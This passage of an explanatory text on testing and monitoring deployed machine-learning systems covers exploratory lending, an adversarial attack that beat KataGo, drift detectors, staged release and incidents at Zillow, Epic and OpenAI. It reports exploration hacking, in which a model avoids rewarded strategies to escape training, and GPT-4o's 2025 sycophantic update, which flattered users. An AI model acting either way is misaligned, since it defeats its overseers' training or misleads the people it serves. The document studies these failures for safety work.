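| 800 | 80,000 | 160 | ±2.8 points |

With 50 loans, the lender could not rule out a repayment rate of 90%, so it would not know whether to change its policy. With 200, the interval would run from about 74% to 86%, which is enough to justify rejecting this group as a whole. Another 600 loans would make the estimate more precise but would not change the decision. If 95% of the rejected applicants would repay, the lender would usually learn from 200 loans that it had been turning away about 9,500 good customers a month.

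An average can hide a group that deserves a different decision. If self-employed people make up 1% of rejected applicants, a random sample of 200 rejected applicants will include about two of them. The lender therefore has to set a separate exploration rate for each kind of applicant it wants to learn about. It can save money by exploring only just below the cut-off, where borrowers are more likely to repay, but it then learns nothing about applicants with lower scores. Exploration should also continue at a low rate after the first results, since applicants change. For a similar reason, an adaptive controller needs inputs that keep varying.

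Even a small number of exploratory loans can help to narrow the intervals in the worst-case retraining described earlier.

#### Who bears the harm

The expected loss in the table covers only the lender. The 40 people who default may also end up with debts and damaged credit records. In a bail experiment, a wrong release could harm someone who had no part in the decision. Catheterising patients at random would expose people to an invasive procedure that their doctors saw no reason to perform.

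Operators can reduce the harm by making exploratory loans smaller, telling applicants about the scheme, or choosing cases that experienced staff consider borderline. Each of these measures also limits what they learn. For example, a borrower who repays a small loan might not be able to repay a large one, and people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

Exploration is unacceptable if a single mistake could cause harm that nobody can repair or compensate for, or if the harm would fall on people who neither benefit from the exploration nor have a say in it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes part of this condition precise. In a safety case, developers use evidence to argue, step by step, that their system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company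 and continues to learn from its errors while in use. Two copies of the system debate whether each answer is right, and the training rewards answers that withstand the debate.

The argument requires a low-stakes setting, in which a few wrong decisions can do only a little damage. If ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the delay before retraining, then ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that behaves as intended, would then grow at most in proportion to:

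ρk√T

The average loss per decision shrinks as T grows, as the system learns to avoid its errors. But this helps only if the operator survives the early errors. If one wrong action could destroy a chemical plant, ρ is the value of the plant and the lives in it, and better decisions afterwards cannot make up for losing them. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument from continued training fails in such high-stakes settings. A developer would need some other guarantee that the system would behave well in situations it had not met in training.

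Delayed outcomes also increase the potential loss. If the lender makes 200 exploratory loans a month and defaults take a year to appear, it will have made 2,400 loans before it learns from the first ones. Retraining more often would not shorten that delay. In the worst case, the lender would have lost 2.16 million by then, which a large bank could absorb but a small lender might not.

The model should not decide what to explore. Buhl and colleagues describe exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce them, and they do not yet know how to rule this out. A lender avoids the problem if it chooses exploratory cases with a random number generator, but for a system that composes long answers or plans, nobody has a complete list of options to choose from.

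### Searching for failures with weaker versions of the system

A failure in a simulator harms nobody, so an operator can search for situations that cause one. But a good system fails so rarely that the search has no examples to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, addressed this by studying earlier versions of the same system, which fail more often.

They tested agents that drive a simulated car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and agents that keep a simulated human body standing, where failure meant falling. During training, they recorded each starting situation, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure. To search for failures in the finished agent, they drew many random starting situations, ran the agent only on the one with the highest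 predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| Median number of runs needed | Car | Standing body |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate by random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. For a typical agent, the predictor cut the number of runs needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the body. The last two rows come from one agent of each kind and give the number of runs needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

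Training the body took fewer than 300,000 runs, so an operator who tested it at random for as many runs would still have had more than a 5% chance of seeing no failure. Random testing was also poor at comparing versions of the agent. After 500,000 runs spread over 50 versions, 36 had never failed, so the test could not rank them. The researchers used the predictor to choose a version that was more than three times as reliable.

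Finding a failure does not show how common it is. The standing agent failed about once in 33 runs when the predictor was used to choose situations, and about once in 110,000 when they were drawn at random. The first rate depends on how much the search favoured risky situations, and the second can't be worked out from it without knowing that. To estimate the true rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which took 15,000 runs. That is about 450 times as many as finding one failure, because the estimate has to cover every important way of failing.

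The method depends on weak versions failing in ways related to those of the finished agent. If training removes all the early faults and creates a new one, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong places, even when the early failures are on record. The researchers also tried rerunning every starting situation in which the agent had failed during training. This usually found failures faster than random testing did, but one of the five standing agents passed every old case and still failed in new ones. A system can therefore pass a test suite made only of past failures and still have the same type of fault.

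### How an adversary beat KataGo

The board game Go shows how much a search for weaknesses can find in a system that ordinary testing suggests is excellent. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than the best human players in ordinary games. Every practice game ended with a known winner, so KataGo got feedback on the positions it reached, but it rarely reached some kinds of position.

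Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. With very little training, it found a trick that made KataGo pass too early when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

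They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move and was already well beyond human strength. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

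The adversary was a weak Go player that human amateurs could beat. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often did not fall until one move before it lost the ring. An operator monitoring that estimate would have had no warning until then. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

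The explanation seems to be poor coverage. KataGo's developer, David Wu, writes in a comment on *Beyond the board* that ring-shaped groups are too rare in self-play for the network to learn how to handle them, and that what it learns about ordinary groups does not carry over well enough. The results of adding such positions to training support this. In December 2022 the project began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. According to *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Since such a small share was enough to start the learning, self-play on its own must have produced far fewer of these positions.

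Self-play has the same advantage as DAgger because the system trains on situations that its own actions lead to. But an opponent with a different style can lead it into situations it didn't train on.

### Why the repairs did not last

The extra practice games protected a 2023 version of KataGo from the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against it. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of its games against the same version.

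Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the network design caused the weakness. The table gives the results against known attacks and against adversaries trained afterwards, along with the number of positions the defender examined per move.

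| Defence | Against known attacks | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practice games from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Defended well against the original adversary | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 positions |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage | Lost 42% at 65,536 positions to one adversary and 81% at 512 to another |
| Different type of network | Lost 2.5% at 512 positions to the original adversary | Lost 78% at 65,536 positions |

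All the adversaries in the last column used some form of ring. The differences between the rings hardly matter to a human player, but a program that had learned to handle one could still lose to the next. Wu explains that rings can vary in size, in the space they enclose, in whether the group inside can survive, and in many other ways that combine into a huge number of cases. An adversary that finds one winning method is unlikely to look for others, so each search reveals one or two faults, and a repair based on them may leave most of the others unfixed.

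Tseng and colleagues also found a fault that doesn't involve a ring of stones. An adversary got a December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board prevented KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo looked further ahead. Wu's best guess is that KataGo had often seen the same shape in games where the rule made no difference, and had learned that the shape was harmless.

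The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round training when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The adversary from the ninth round, which had trained longer, still won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 positions per move. Someone who had tested only the first adversary might have wrongly concluded that deeper look-ahead had solved the problem. A search for attacks that finds little is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if it was short or always started from the same place.

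Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because the ring attack also beat a different type of network. A program that only faces a copy of itself may never have reason to try certain positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding ways to generate attacks with less computing, since the attacks in their nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as the defences. They had not tested either idea.

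### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve at ordinary Go. Its volunteers have generated more than 95 million training games, and the project announced a very strong new network on its website in April 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, says in *Transformers are here* that newer transformer networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither announcement includes results against a newly trained adversary. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still includes circular groups among the weaknesses he discusses.

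Two events in the summer of 2026 provide limited new evidence. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one in July. Shin had a two-stone head start and won the deciding game with calm, territorial play, so the result is better evidence of the gap in ordinary strength than of errors in neglected positions. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the champion Ke Jie said in an August livestream that a person can beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately foolish, chaotic moves. This fits the earlier research, but Ke did not describe a test of any current network. It is still unknown whether the newest versions of KataGo would withstand a fresh search for weaknesses.

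### After a search finds a failure

Once a search has found a failure, the operator should describe that kind of case as broadly as the evidence allows and look for it in the logs of real use. The operator can then count how often such cases occur and audit a large share of them to learn how often the system gets them wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives the frequency of the failure in real use, which the search could not measure.

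To test a repair, the operator can keep some variants of the failure out of the training data and test the repaired system on them. A system that handles only the variants it trained on has probably not learned the general rule. The operator should then run a new search for failures from a different starting point, because all the Go defences would have looked successful if tested only against the old attack.

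How often a failure occurs may also change once people know about it. Ring positions were so rare in ordinary games that KataGo's users had apparently never exploited them in the years before the research. After the researchers published their method, other players used it to beat several leading Go programs. KataGo's fault had not changed, but how often it showed up now depended on how many opponents knew about it.

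## Monitoring a running system and limiting the damage

A system that passed every test can start to fail when the cases it receives change, so the operator has to keep checking it in use. The simplest monitor is a count, such as the daily number of Portuguese invoices in the opening example.

A counter covers only the unobserved regions the operator already knows about. To notice other changes before true outcomes arrive, the operator can monitor the model's inputs, outputs and confidence, or measure how often several models disagree.

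### What each signal detects

| Signal | Changes it can detect | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New kinds of case, a different mix of cases, faulty sensors | A new correct answer for the same input |
| Outputs | Changed outcome rates, and input changes that alter the predictions | Errors that leave the mix of predictions the same |
| Confidence | More cases close to the model's dividing line between answers | Confident mistakes |
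| Disagreement between models | Cases for which the training data allow several answers | Mistakes that all the models share |

Some of these signals can also be used to estimate what has changed. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and 5% of patients are sick. It then flags 14% of all patients. If that share rises to 26%, the share of sick patients must have risen to 20%, because 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) develops this method. It assumes that sick and healthy patients each still produce the same readings as before. If a faulty sensor caused the extra flags, the estimate is wrong.

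In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimate a model's error rate on new cases from its confidence. If the model gets 8% of its test cases wrong, they find the confidence level that 8% of the test cases fall below. If 15% of new cases fall below that level, they estimate an error rate of 15%. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

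### Why no label-free monitor works without assumptions

A label-free monitor uses no true outcomes, so it can miss a change in the correct answer when the inputs stay the same. Suppose a new tax rule changes the correct account code for hotel bills, but the bills stay the same. The model keeps assigning the old code with its usual confidence, and other models trained on the same records also assign the old code. Every hotel bill now gets the wrong code, but none of the four signals changes.

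Once the models are fixed, their outputs, confidence and disagreements depend only on the inputs. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so do the distributions of these signals. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm therefore has only a 1% chance of raising an alarm about the new tax rule.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a version of this result and tests it on images. Pooled uncertainty scores from 10,000 images distinguished corrupted images from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the correct labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, the same as guessing. Sanderink also tested a model that ranks shares. Pooled uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying days when the rankings were bad (0.55), while an index based on how earlier rankings had turned out reached 0.72. An alarm based on partial results,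 available before the full 20-day outcome, went off a median of 25 trading days earlier than one based on a slow average of full outcomes. An operator with slow feedback should therefore look for an early outcome that predicts the final one.

Pure changes of this kind are probably uncommon, since a new tax rule, for example, may also change the wording on the bills. But an operator who relies on such traces is making an assumption. Garg and colleagues proved that nobody can determine a model's accuracy from new inputs alone without assuming enough about the shift to determine how those inputs relate to the outcomes.

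Even a visible change in the inputs can have two causes with different implications. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because a software fault has replaced some of the activity records with zeros, although nothing about the subscribers has changed. The researchers simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in a number from 0 to 1. The table gives the average error of the estimate under three assumptions.

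| What really happened | Assuming no change in performance | Assuming listeners changed | Assuming the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault erased half the activity records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened at once, assuming no change gave the best estimate. Leest and colleagues recommend logging faults in the software that prepares the data, so that engineers know how much of a shift those faults cause.

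A few true outcomes remove the need for many of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with many guesses. Suppose a second model checks 10,000 invoices and flags 5% as wrong. A clerk checks a separate audit sample of 200 and finds 10% wrong, while the second model flags 4% of the same 200. The corrected estimate is 5% + (10% − 4%), or 11%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, and a good second model makes it more precise than the clerk's checks alone. The method limits false alarms without assuming anything about the quality of the guesses.

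### A sequential test, step by step

A monitor that tests for a shift every day will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. If each daily test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 97%. A sequential test limits this risk over the whole period. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, designed one for robots that repeat the same task:

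1. Set aside some old samples, and train a small neural network on the others to tell earlier samples from later ones.
2. When a new sample arrives, pair it with a randomly chosen sample from those set aside, and let the network guess which is newer.
3. Keep a score, M, that starts at 1. Multiply it by 1.46 if the guess is right and by 0.54 if it is wrong.
4. Raise an alarm if M reaches 100. Otherwise, add the new sample to the network's training data and continue from step 2.

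After n guesses, S of them right, the score is:

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

If nothing has changed, no network can do better than chance, so each guess is right half the time. The multipliers 1.46 and 0.54 average 1, so the expected value of the next score equals the current score. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, because if the chance were higher, stopping at 100 would leave more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the test runs.

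If the data have changed, the score can grow quickly. Thirteen right guesses in a row take it from 1 to about 140. The score typically reaches 100 after about 17 samples if the network is right 90% of the time, and after about 58 if it is right 70% of the time. But if the network is right less than 62% of the time, the score tends to shrink, so the test usually misses small shifts. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would give the same guarantee and detect a shift even if the network is right only 60% of the time, but this would take about 230 samples.

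The guarantee holds only if old and new samples are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Successive camera images from the same journey are too alike to meet this condition, so Luo and colleagues used one image per journey.

### The taxiing experiment

In 2022, Luo and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator. A neural network used images from a camera on the plane to estimate its distance from the runway's centre line, and a controller used that estimate to steer. The network had trained only on morning images. When the researchers ran it from 5 pm onwards, the plane consistently failed to stay on course after about 6:20 pm.

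They compared their detector with an existing martingale test, which measures how unusual each image is, and with a version of that test that uses neural network features instead of raw images. The images came from a plane that steered with the simulator's true position and stayed on the runway, so the detectors had to recognise the fading light itself.

| Detector | Average time of alarm | Compared with the failure at 6:20 pm | Trials with no alarm |
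|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing which image is newer | 5:12 pm | 68 minutes before | 0 of 100 |
| Existing test with network features | 5:30 pm | 50 minutes before | 1 of 100 |
| Existing test on raw images | 7:25 pm | 65 minutes after | 34 of 100 |

In 300 trials without a shift, the new detector raised two false alarms, within its 1% limit.

All three detectors had the same false-alarm guarantee, but it does not cover how soon an alarm comes, and one detector was too slow to be useful. The warning time also depends on traffic. The best detector needed about 14 journeys, and the simulation had about 72 an hour. At an airport with six an hour, 14 journeys would take more than two hours, so the alarm could come after the failure. Other monitors also have to wait for enough data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger batches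 of images generally made shifts easier to detect, but larger batches take longer to collect.

The alarm at 5:12 pm meant that the images had changed, not that the plane was about to leave the runway. The operator had 68 minutes because the vision system tolerated some loss of light. A less tolerant system could have failed before the alarm.

### Finding the cause and ignoring harmless changes

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) ran one such test on the camera images and another on the system's outputs. A degraded camera was expected to change only the images, and a new airport to change both. In the simulator, the tests identified camera noise after about 15 journeys and a new airport after about 22, compared with 38 and 63 for the older method. Telling the two problems apart matters because a bad camera should be replaced, while a new airport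 calls for more training data. The tests could fail to do so if the camera became so bad that the outputs changed too.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a test that uses only inputs with one that also uses true outcomes. The method adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm only if adapting isn't enough. If only the outcome test raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, for example because a new microbe causes severe sepsis in children. The method can detect this only after the diagnoses arrive.

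Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect harmful shifts without outcome data. They generate many plausible variants of a model's last layer and measure how strongly the most extreme one disagrees with the original. With 50 new cases, the method detected a harmful change in tissue images from other hospitals 99% of the time. For heart-disease records, the rate was 69% and varied widely between runs. The method raised few alarms on later records from a hospital dataset where the model's accuracy had hardly declined.

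*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to models that make predictions from tables of data. Its method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict its own predictions on new cases while staying correct on some old ones. If the new cases resemble the old, the two aims conflict and the error on the old cases stays high. An unusually low error on the old cases therefore triggers the alarm.

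They tested CALD and 15 other methods on seven harmful shifts, in which accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven harmless ones. The table shows average results for CALD and one monitor of each other kind, all set to a 5% false-alarm rate when nothing had changed.

| Signal | Alarm after a harmful shift | No alarm after a harmless shift |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (a test called D-MMD) | 94% | 17% |
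| Outputs (BBSD) | 88% | 47% |
| Confidence (highest predicted probability) | 95% | 45% |
| Disagreement (CALD, with the TabICL model) | 95% | 57% |

CALD does only modestly better than simple confidence, and its averages fell to 77% and 47% with another model, TabPFN. On one dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, and CALD never raised an alarm, while the other three monitors did every time. On two other harmless shifts, however, CALD almost always raised a false alarm. The researchers had tuned CALD on examples of the shifts, which an operator would not have, but a fixed setting did about as well on average.

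Monitors of this kind inevitably raise some false alarms. A model's accuracy changes only if more or fewer cases fall where it makes mistakes, but these monitors also respond to shifts among cases the model handles well. An alarm is therefore a good reason to order an audit sample, but it isn't proof of harm.

### Early-warning signs of a threshold

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach the point of instability. *Learning from the past* (2024) explains that this critical slowing down appears in noisy measurements as higher variance and higher correlation between each measurement and the next. In the simplest model, each deviation from normal is φ times the previous one plus random noise. A disturbance shrinks by half in one step at φ = 0.5, in about 7 steps at 0.9, and in 69 steps at 0.99. At φ = 1, the system no longer recovers.

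van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, looked for these signs in 247 flights of a small drone with intact or damaged propellers. The drone consistently lost control when about 30% of a blade was missing, and occasionally at 15%. At 10% it still flew normally, but the correlation between successive rotor speeds had risen. A reading at 10% damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, and at 15% damage 76% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A single reading is therefore weak evidence. The method also needs measurements from a healthy system for comparison and doesn't indicate how close the threshold is.

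The mathematics used for the drone, whose controllers were not learned models, also applies to some adaptive controllers. In Åström's example, each step multiplied a deviation by about −0.9 before the target changed, and the output became unstable once this factor fell below −1. Because the deviations change sign at every step, the correlation between successive outputs would approach −1 instead of 1. A monitor that checked only for a rising correlation would miss this, but the growing variance would still be visible.

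These early-warning signs are less well supported for other learned systems. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that some models that train on their own outputs collapse abruptly, without a gradual slowing of recovery beforehand. A model that reads each invoice separately has no state that could recover from a disturbance, and buying a Portuguese subsidiary raises exposure to its errors without moving it toward a threshold. The signs are therefore worth monitoring in feedback loops, but their absence is not evidence that a system is safe.

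### Limiting the damage

An alert helps only if somebody can act on it in time. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment what the immediate response to each alert will be. Some measures can handle faster failures than others.

| Measure | Failures it can limit |
|---|---|
| Staged release | Faults in a new version that become known before the next stage begins, often after days or weeks |
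| Abstention and fallback | Immediate failures, if the individual case looks suspicious; otherwise only failures slower than the monitor |
| Caps on scale or loss | Failures of any speed, including ones nobody has noticed |
| Rollback | Failures slower than the time needed to notice them and switch back |

#### Staged release

In a staged release, a new version handles a small share of cases first and gets more only if the results are good. Suppose the invoice company processes 100,000 invoices a day, and a new version of its model gets 3% wrong instead of 1%. The company discovers mistakes three days later, so it has the first day's results at the end of day 4 and then returns to the old version.

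| Share given to the new version on days 1 to 4 | Invoices it handles | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% every day | 400,000 | 8,000 |
| 1%, 10%, 50%, 100% | 161,000 | 3,220 |
| 1% every day | 4,000 | 80 |

The second plan expands faster than the results arrive, so it is less cautious than it looks. Each stage has to last longer than the feedback delay. In the third plan, the first day's 1,000 invoices would contain about 30 mistakes instead of 10, a large enough increase to notice.

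The company should choose the invoices for the first stage at random, because a trial on English invoices would not show how the system handles Portuguese ones. A small stage, like any small test, also misses most rare faults. A staged release does not protect against changes in the world after the last stage.

#### Abstention and fallback

A system abstains when it declines to decide a case and passes it to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler program. It can do this before any harm occurs, but it will still act on wrong decisions it is confident in. The fallback also needs enough capacity. If clerks can check 2,000 invoices a day and an alarm sends them 30,000, most of the invoices will wait or be checked carelessly.

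Abstaining can do more harm than good. In Sanderink's simulated share trading, a rule based on past outcomes stopped all trading on 47% of days, and 80% of those days were bad for the model. But the complete set of safeguards lowered the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, from 2.73 to 1.88, and reduced the largest loss in a crisis only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

#### Caps on scale or loss

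A cap limits harm even if every monitor fails. If the company lets the model pay at most €5,000 a day to suppliers whose invoices nobody checks, and an audit takes place every 30 days, the company can lose at most €150,000 between audits. The cap has to apply to the daily total, since thousands of small payments can each stay below a per-payment limit and still add up to a large loss.

The company could also cap exposure directly. If it had let the model process Portuguese invoices unchecked only up to 2% of all invoices, the rest would have gone to people who could read them after the company bought the subsidiary. Even if the model got every unchecked invoice wrong, the total error rate would have risen by at most 2 percentage points. Whenever the cap applies, work is slower and the company pays more in wages, even if the model would have been right.

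#### Rollback

Rolling back to an earlier version requires a saved copy of the model and of the software that prepares its data, and staff who have practised the switch. If the model learns while it runs, the operator also has to freeze its updates, or the restored copy may drift in the same way. If noticing a fault takes three days and switching back takes an hour, a faster switch will hardly reduce the damage, so the operator should try to notice faults sooner.

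Rolling back to an earlier version of the model cannot recover money already paid to the wrong supplier. It also fails when the errors come from a change in the world that no version has learned. After the new tax rule, every earlier version would assign the same outdated code to hotel bills, so the company would have to send those bills to its clerks until it had a corrected model.

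## Working out why a deployed system failed suddenly

After a sudden failure, an operator needs to know whether the hidden error grew, exposure to it suddenly increased, or someone began measuring an error that was already there. Which of these happened determines how to repair the system and whether a rollback would help.

### Rebuilding the error rate

An operator who has kept the system's inputs, outputs and old versions can usually find the cause in six steps.

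1. Define the error so that a person can check for it, and choose several dates before and after the failure.
2. Draw a random sample of stored inputs from each date, including cases that nobody was checking. The same people should judge all of them by the same rules, without knowing which date each case comes from.
3. Count the exposure on each date from the logs.
4. Run the old version of the model and the current one on both the old and the new cases.
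5. Compare the stored outputs with what the same version produces when it runs again.
6. Find out when anyone first measured this kind of error.

Suppose the invoice company finds errors in 30% of its Portuguese invoices in June and wants to know what has changed since January. The fourth step gives four error rates, and their pattern indicates the cause.

| Cause | Old model, January invoices | Old model, June invoices | New model, January invoices | New model, June invoices |
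|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invoices changed | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| An update made the model worse | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| The update fails only on something new in the invoices | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| The error never grew | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

About 60 invoices from each month are usually enough to tell a 10% error rate from a 30% one. If the error rate never grew, the exposure count shows whether the company received more Portuguese invoices. If exposure was steady too, only the measurement is new.

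The fifth step catches faults outside the model. If a broken server garbled the answers in June, rerunning the model on a healthy server will produce good answers and the table above will show nothing wrong, but the stored answers will differ from the rerun. A chatbot's answers vary from run to run anyway, so the operator should compare this difference with the difference between two reruns.

The method has limits. The checkers have to judge January's invoices by January's tax rules. Rerunning an agent tests only single steps, because a different action would have led to a different situation. Rerunning a system also can't show whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

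If the inputs are gone, the operator can still sort the known errors by the date they happened instead of the date someone reported them. This often makes a sudden rise in complaints look much more gradual.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. The amount it could afford to pay for a home depended on a forecast of the resale price, and it could check that forecast only when the home sold.

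In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Even if every home it sold had been bought that quarter, 69% of the quarter's purchases had no resale price by the end of it. Zillow Group (2021) told investors that it lacked the capacity to resell homes quickly, which pushed some sales into the next quarter. This delayed both the revenue and the feedback from resale prices.

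Zillow's first public explanation was this backlog. In October it stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, citing renovation delays and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). On November 2 it announced that it would close the business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow Offers lost more than $380 million in total for the quarter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

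The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter. Zillow was then trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it had overpaid by very roughly 8%. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought, presumably because it had already signed contracts to buy them.

Zillow's exposure clearly jumped. Its forecasts probably got worse too, but the published figures don't show by how much because they combine all the homes bought in a quarter. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found prices too hard to predict about six months ahead. If so, the forecasts may have been unreliable from the start. The errors could have gone unnoticed while prices were rising faster than expected, because a bad forecast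 makes money in those conditions and few companies investigate an unexpected profit.

To settle the question, Zillow would need to plot the forecast error by month of purchase. The figures for the most recent months could be misleading, because the homes that sell first may be the ones it priced most realistically. Zillow could have learned some of this earlier by forecasting the prices of homes that other people were selling. A cap on the number of unsold homes would have limited the loss however wrong the forecasts were.

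### Epic's sepsis model

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported the outside validation of Epic's sepsis model mentioned earlier in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 the developer had reported.

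Sepsis developed in 7% of the stays. The model missed most of these cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

The two sets of figures, about 0.8 and 0.63, come from different hospitals and use different definitions of sepsis, so they don't establish that the model got worse. Nobody had measured the same hospital twice in the same way. The model may have performed this poorly in Michigan from the day it was installed, and we can safely conclude only that its performance was measured late.

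A hospital that kept its records could run the original model on each year's patients and see whether the AUROC fell, because sepsis diagnoses eventually reach the records even when the model raised no alert. But an alert may lead to treatment that prevents sepsis, which makes a correct alert look false. To avoid this, a hospital can run the model for a few months before showing its alerts to staff.

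Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures are for the original version, so they are not evidence of how well the revised one works at any particular hospital.

### GPT-4o and flattery

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and all users had it the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of how the update got through testing.

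| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process, although OpenAI had related research under way |

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

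A larger user trial would probably not have helped, because it would still have measured approval, which was the wrong thing to measure. Training had the same weakness, since the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes this reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also included several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone.

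OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so the problem could affect a great many conversations in only a few days.

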